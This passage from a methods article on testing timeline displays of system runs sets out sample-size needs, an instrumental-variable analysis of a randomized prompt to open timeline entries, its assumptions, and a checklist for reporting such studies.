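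Detecting a change in validation success takes far more people because a single yes-or-no judgment contains little information. By Cohen's figures, detecting a rise from 40% to 50% correct takes 392 people per group, with one judgment each.

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two displays are equally good. Brysbaert calculates that showing the difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction requires 430 people per group, or 215 in a within-person design. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged that their study had low power, and their interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

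### Does opening the timeline help?

If the timeline group does better, the researcher will want to know whether opening the entries made the difference. Suppose the 30% of the group who opened at least one entry recalled 0.83 of the steps on average, and the others recalled 0.53. This comparison alone doesn't show that opening an entry raises recall by 0.30.

But as with cross-checking, careful people may open more entries and also remember more regardless of how many they open. The bias could also go the other way, if people open entries because they are lost. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the problem with a model in which people choose between hunting and fishing. If everyone picks the occupation they are better at, comparing the catches of hunters and fishers doesn't show what a hunter would catch by fishing. Adjusting for education or experience helps only if these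 account for the choice.

The researcher can't force people to read the timeline, but can randomly choose whom to prompt. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) describes this randomized encouragement design as a way to randomize encouragement when researchers can't randomize the treatment itself. In a follow-up study, 120 people get the timeline, and the researcher messages a random half of them, asking them to open its entries.

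| | Prompted (60 people) | Not prompted (60 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one entry | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Mean step recall | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The prompt raised average recall by 0.08, but it changed whether people opened an entry for only half of them. If the whole gain came from that half, their average gain must be twice as large:

effect per opening = (0.70 − 0.62) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16

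That is 1.6 more steps out of ten, about half the estimate from comparing openers with non-openers. With a standard deviation of 0.16, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.08 runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. The interval for the effect per opening therefore runs from about 0.04 to 0.28, and would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the opening rates.

*The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) calls 0.08 the intention-to-treat effect and 0.16 the complier average causal effect. A company deciding whether to add the prompt needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some users will ignore the prompt. The complier average causal effect is useful to a designer who wants to know whether the entries are worth opening.

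Economists call a random prompt of this kind an instrumental variable, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces the method through encouragement experiments. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved when the ratio has this meaning. For the timeline, the assumptions are:

- **Random prompting.** Chance alone decides who gets the prompt.
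- **An effect on opening.** The prompt changes how many people open an entry. This is the only assumption the data can confirm directly, here with 80% against 30%.
- **No other route.** The prompt affects recall only by getting people to open an entry.
- **No defiance.** Nobody who would have opened an entry refuses to because of the prompt.
- **No spillover.** Prompting one person doesn't affect another person's opening or recall.

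Random assignment doesn't guarantee the third assumption, as Imbens and Angrist point out, and it is the one most likely to fail here because a prompt to open the timeline also suggests that something in the run deserves attention. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) argues that the assumption is likely to fail among people who would always take the treatment and people who never would. In this study, 30% would open an entry without the prompt. If the prompt made them read more closely and raised their recall by 0.10, they would account for 0.03 of the overall gain of 0.08. That leaves 0.05 for the 50% who would open an entry only if prompted, so the true effect would be 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 instead of 0.16.

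The researcher can reduce this problem by sending the other group a message of the same length that asks them to review the run but doesn't mention the timeline. Both groups then get the hint that the run deserves attention. This is only a partial solution, because the timeline prompt may still lead people who would have opened one entry to open five. If participants work together and might pass the prompt on, the researcher can prompt whole teams instead of individuals, but then needs many teams.

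Even if every assumption holds, 0.16 applies only to the half of participants whose behavior the prompt changed. It doesn't measure what the 20% who ignored the prompt would have gained, or how much the people who open entries anyway benefit from them.

### What to disclose and what to look for

A report on the study should include:

- how the researcher chose the runs, which contained errors, and whether people saw them live or recorded
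- the reference list, with its consequential steps, who checked it, and whether they finished before seeing any answers
- the full content of each display, and what stayed open during each test
- the instructions, questions and answer options, in the order people saw them
- the delay before the later test, and what people looked up in the meantime
- the reason for the sample size, and how many people the researcher assigned, lost and analyzed in each group
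- how many raters scored the accounts, how well they agreed, and whether they knew which display each person had used
- the control group's score, overall and for each step
- opening rates in each group, with everyone analyzed in the group to which chance assigned them
- an estimate and interval for every planned measure, including the disappointing ones

A reader should first check whether each display was tested with its own tasks, as in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and whether the questions match the new display's panels, as in the AgentTrace test.

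Mistakes in the analysis can also undermine a study. Dropping the prompted people who never opened the timeline undoes the randomization, because the unprompted group still contains people who would have ignored the prompt. Some researchers report that a display helped beginners but not experts because the result was significant only for beginners, but this doesn't test whether the display's effect differs between the groups. Brysbaert estimates that establishing such a pattern takes about 100 people in each group, even if everyone uses both displays and the effect among beginners is 0.4 standard deviations.
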